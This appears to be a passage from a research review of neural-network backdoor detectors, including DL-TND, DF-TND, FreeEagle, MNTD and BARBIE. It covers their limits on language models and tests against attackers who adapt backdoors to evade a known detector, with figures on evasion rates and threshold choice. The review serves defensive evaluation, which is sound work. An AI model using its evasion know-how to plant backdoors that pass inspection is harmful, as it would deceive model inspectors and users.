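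The study proposes convergence speed as a new signal. An iterative search converges when further steps stop improving the result. FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE all run such searches but use only the final results, not the number of steps. If a search needs about 40 steps to reach each of nine classes and 12 to reach the tenth, the tenth may be easier to reach, even if all ten searches end with similar values. This resembles the original shortcut hypothesis, with ease measured in steps instead of pixels.

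The researchers used convergence speed to trace the cause of the remaining weaknesses and to build a detector, which they report outperforms the existing ones. Convergence speed also has a scale problem, because the number of steps depends on the step size and on how steeply the network's outputs change. Comparing classes within one network should remove part of this dependence. HTell and DFBScanner don't run a search, so they couldn't use convergence speed without adding one.

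Pre-training can help weight classifiers. If the original network is public, an inspector can subtract its weights and look only at what the uploader changed. The inspector must know which network the uploader started from, and still needs labelled examples to tell a suspicious change from an ordinary one.

### Language models

Most of these methods check each class to see whether one stands out. A language model has no short list of classes to check, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, typically from tens of thousands of possible tokens, and an attacker's target may be a whole sentence or a kind of behaviour.

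At the roughly 20 seconds per class that Fu and colleagues give for FreeEagle, checking each of 50,000 tokens once would take more than 11 days. A two-token target has 2.5 billion possibilities. HTell would be fast enough to test the first token, since a language model also has a last layer that gives every token a score. But common words should receive high scores in clean models too, and a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code needn't favour any particular word. Yu and colleagues say that tasks other than classification would need new statistics and new places to insert the random vectors.

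Some language tasks have only a few fixed answers. A sentiment classifier, for example, may choose only between "positive" and "negative". A detector can scan both answers, but two are too few for an outlier rule like FreeEagle's, which uses quartiles.

Searching for the trigger is also awkward because a word can't change gradually the way a pixel can. A search can adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any real word. Artificial internal representations pose the same problem, because there may be no input that produces them.

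Methods that analyze weights don't need the list of answers. Huster and colleagues applied the same linear classifier to TrojAI's language rounds, which cover sentiment, question answering and named-entity recognition. The question-answering round supplied 120 labelled networks across three architectures. Such methods also depend on how the reference models were trained, as Khilar's false alarms on clean language models showed.

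Another approach checks a model's answers during use rather than judging the model in advance. Huster and colleagues describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, a 2024 method that has a language model write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning fits the final answer. If a trigger forces the answer, the two may disagree. The method needs no list of targets and avoids computing gradients, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. But it can reveal a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so a company vetting a model before use would learn nothing from clean prompts.

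## Attackers who know the test

Nearly all the backdoored networks tested so far came from people who weren't trying to hide the backdoor from the detector. An attacker has good reason to hide it. Wang and colleagues published their code, so an attacker can run both DL-TND and DF-TND on a network before sharing it.

"Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks" varies the trigger, network design, dataset and share of poisoned images in its experiments. It specifies what the detector can access, but not what the attacker knows about the detector. It includes no attacker who knows the detection method and builds the backdoor with it in mind.

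### Three backdoors that pass

Suppose a model-sharing site inspects three road-sign classifiers, each with a backdoor, and all three pass.

One uploader poisoned so few training images that the sticker triggers the backdoor on only three in ten stop signs. This weak backdoor leaves little for the detector to find.

Another uploader, who had never heard of the detector, wanted the sticker to affect only stop signs and so chose a class-specific backdoor. This unusual kind of backdoor breaks one of the detector's assumptions, so it passed the test by luck.

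Only the last uploader built a backdoor to pass the detector. The uploader had a copy of the detector and adjusted the network until it passed, while the sticker kept working on 95% of signs.

Experiments on weak backdoors provide little evidence about backdoors designed to evade detection. In the 2020 tests, the AUROC of both detectors fell along with the attack success rate, but the researchers varied only the share of poisoned images, which affects both success and visibility. An attacker who knows the detector can change other things, so these four measurements can't show whether some network could keep a success rate of 99% and still get a low score.

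Experiments on unusual backdoors have a similar limit, because they test a detector on triggers chosen for reasons other than evading it. DF-TND caught 90% of the class-agnostic photo-filter backdoors on one network design, but this result covers only that filter on that design. An attacker who knows the method can use other triggers. DL-TND relies on several premises, and it can fail if any one of them is false.

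A detection rate is also an average over the networks that researchers happened to train, but an attacker chooses which network to upload. At a threshold of 0.7, DL-TND detected 82 of the 85 backdoored networks, or 96%. An attacker who had all 85 and could see their scores would upload one of the three it missed and evade detection.

### What a sound test would specify

Evaluators should state what they assume the attacker knows. The attacker may know only that some detector is in use, or may also know the method, the code and its settings, or even the exact random numbers that the inspector will draw. A detector that works against the first of these attackers may fail against the last. Because the code for DL-TND and DF-TND is public, it is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows everything except the inspector's photographs, the random noise and perhaps the threshold.

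Evaluators should also report how well the backdoor still works, because a network whose trigger has stopped working will often pass, and should. Suppose a detector catches 99% of ordinary backdoors and 40% of adapted ones. The attacker has succeeded if the adapted triggers still work on 95% of images, but has mostly removed the backdoor if they work on only 5%.

Accuracy on clean images matters for the same reason. If the adaptation lowers a road-sign classifier's accuracy from 97% to 80%, few people will use the classifier, even if it passes the test.

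Researchers should fix the detection threshold before they see any network adapted to evade the test, because an inspector has to do the same. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can hide a detector's failure at the one the inspector chose. Suppose clean networks score between 0.1 and 0.3, ordinary backdoored networks score 0.9, and adapted ones score 0.4. Every adapted network ranks above every clean one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But an inspector who set the threshold at 0.7 after looking at ordinary backdoors would miss every adapted network.

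Even a test that meets all these conditions can prove only that a detector is vulnerable. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the detection rate under attack is an upper limit on the detector's rate against the best attacker. Most of the available tests come from the detectors' own developers, who have less reason than an attacker to keep looking for a better attack.

### A detector that hides part of itself

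Xu and colleagues assumed the most informed attacker, who knows the exact inputs that their detector, MNTD, feeds to a network and all the weights of the classifier it applies to the outputs. Such an attacker could always evade MNTD, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success. Against attackers without this knowledge, MNTD's AUROC averaged 0.97.

An inspector could keep the classifier's weights secret, but they might leak. Xu and colleagues proposed a version in which the weights are easy to replace. The inspector draws them at random, leaves them fixed, and optimises only the inputs. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still doesn't know which weights the inspector drew, and has to design the attack using a guess.

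An inspector could draw new weights for each batch of networks, or even for each network, because doing so takes fairly little time. In the experiments on handwritten digits, training the 4,096 shadow networks took about 14 hours, but the inspector does that only once. Training the original version's classifier took about two minutes.

The researchers tested the randomised version on nine combinations of task and trigger, covering images, speech, text and tabular records. Against ordinary backdoors, its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to almost 1 and averaged 0.96. Against attackers who had prepared with their own random weights, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 and averaged 0.89. The lowest figure was for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

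This is a large improvement on a detector that an informed attacker always evades. The test specifies the attacker's knowledge carefully, but the results are AUROCs, so they don't measure how many adapted networks would pass at a threshold fixed in advance. They also come from only one attack strategy against the randomised version, and a better strategy could only lower them.

### What evasion cost the attacker of FreeEagle

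Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle, which searches for artificial inputs to a network's later layers, against two adaptations of their own. They used class-agnostic backdoors with patch, blended and filter triggers. The stronger adaptation has a setting that trades the backdoor's success for concealment, and they tried three values of it. The table gives the share of backdoored networks that FreeEagle caught:

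| Backdoor | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 99% | 88% |
| Milder adaptation | 93% | 82% |
| Stronger adaptation, least evasive setting | 87% | 76% |
| Stronger adaptation, middle setting | 79% | 67% |
| Stronger adaptation, most evasive setting | 44% | 43% |

FreeEagle flagged between 2% and 5% of clean networks in each case.

On traffic signs, FreeEagle flagged only 44% of the backdoored networks under the most evasive setting, but the attack success rate also fell to about 5%. FreeEagle flagged just 2% of clean networks, so it was still picking up traces of the weakened backdoor. Fu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't evade FreeEagle without making the backdoor much less useful.

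The less evasive settings in the other rows preserve more of the backdoor's success, yet on traffic signs they still raise the share of missed networks from 1% to 13% and 21%. Those rates may be enough for an attacker who can upload many networks. The tests also leave out class-specific backdoors, which FreeEagle finds harder to detect even when no one has adapted them to evade detection.

Whether FreeEagle detects an adapted backdoor can depend on the threshold. Clean networks should get a final score close to 0. A traffic-sign network with an ordinary backdoor scored 63.96, and one with the milder adaptation scored 2.35, which is 96% lower but still well above 0. Fu and colleagues set their threshold by limiting false alarms on clean networks, which keeps it low. An inspector using a threshold of about 32, halfway between the clean and ordinary backdoored scores, would have missed the adapted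 network.

### BARBIE's claim of robustness

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim, which is that adaptive attacks can hardly compromise their detector, BARBIE. It measures how easily one internal representation displaces another. They devised two attacks against it and tested them on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ten ImageNet classes. BARBIE caught at least 99.7% of the backdoored networks in every test and flagged between 0.3% and 3.7% of clean ones.

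The researchers set the limits that separate normal from abnormal scores using only clean networks and kept them the same for every attack on a given dataset, so the test meets the condition that the threshold be fixed beforehand. But they also chose other settings separately for each dataset, and changing one of these raised the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 97%. They explain some of these choices by their effect on detection, which suggests that they had already seen results for backdoored networks.

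The bigger concern is that the two attacks may have been weak. With ordinary class-specific patch backdoors, BARBIE caught 95% of the digit networks and 93% of the CIFAR-10 networks. When the researchers adapted these backdoors to evade it, BARBIE caught all of them. The adaptation made the backdoors easier to detect, so an attacker would have no reason to use it. Neither attack directly targeted the score that BARBIE computes, whereas the attack on MNTD targeted that detector's output. The results tables list detection rates and false alarms but not how well the adapted backdoors worked.

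BARBIE's developers also tested it on two published attacks with "adaptive" in their names. BARBIE caught at least 99.6% of the networks backdoored by these attacks on the same four datasets, while FreeEagle caught between 24% and 97%, depending on the attack and dataset. Other researchers designed the attacks to evade earlier methods that look for poisoned examples, so they test BARBIE on unusual backdoors rather than on ones built to evade it.

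DRUPE, a published attack that wasn't designed to evade BARBIE, did so more often than either of the two attacks that were. It plants a backdoor that is meant to be hard to notice in an encoder, a general-purpose network that turns images into representations on which other people build classifiers. BARBIE caught 74% of the resulting networks on one task and 86% on another, compared with 98% and 99% for an older attack on encoders. The experiments with encoders used a slightly modified version of BARBIE, so these rates aren't strictly comparable with those on ordinary classifiers.

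An attacker may also be able to plant backdoored networks among the supposedly clean ones that set BARBIE's normal range, since some of these may come from the same public sites as the suspect network. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making 5% or 10% of the reference set backdoored networks and filtering out statistical outliers before setting the limits. In every test, BARBIE still detected at least 77% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged at most 7.4% of clean ones. Calibrating DF-TND's threshold on downloaded networks carries the same risk.

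### Broader evidence and a theoretical limit

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports that informed attackers evaded four detectors (MNTD, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR) while keeping high accuracy on both clean and triggered inputs. Two of MNTD's developers co-wrote the paper, so they were testing a method they had helped create.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. An attacker can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if the inspector can only query it. In some simple models built on random features, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the inspector can read every weight.

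An inspector who has downloaded a network can read its weights, so the relevant result is the one for simple models. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, that proof rules out a detector guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor equally well in a ResNet-50 trained on poisoned photographs, which is far more complex than the models in the proof.

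### What remains unknown about DL-TND and DF-TND

None of these tests includes DL-TND or DF-TND. Fu and colleagues ran DF-TND only on ordinary backdoors, and neither method was among the four detectors evaded in 2024.

Attacks that evade Neural Cleanse might also evade DL-TND, because the two methods run similar searches. But they apply different criteria to the results, so a network that passes one test could still fail the other.

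It is also unclear whether either detector benefits from randomness as the modified MNTD does. The attacker doesn't know which photographs or noise images the inspector will use, but DF-TND did equally well with photographs and noise in the original tests. If its result hardly depends on the starting image, keeping that image secret gives little protection.

The lack of a test against attackers who know the detector may not matter much in practice for DF-TND. It missed most ordinary backdoors in Fu and colleagues' tests, so most attackers could evade it without knowing anything about it. Such a test matters more for DL-TND, because its original results were strong enough that someone might trust a model that passes.

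Suppose one network in 100 on a sharing site has a backdoor. At the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured with a threshold of 0.7, a network that passes DL-TND has about a 0.04% chance of having a backdoor. If attackers could reduce the detection rate to 44%, the chance would be about 0.6%. If they could always evade the detector, it would be about 1%, the same as before the inspection.
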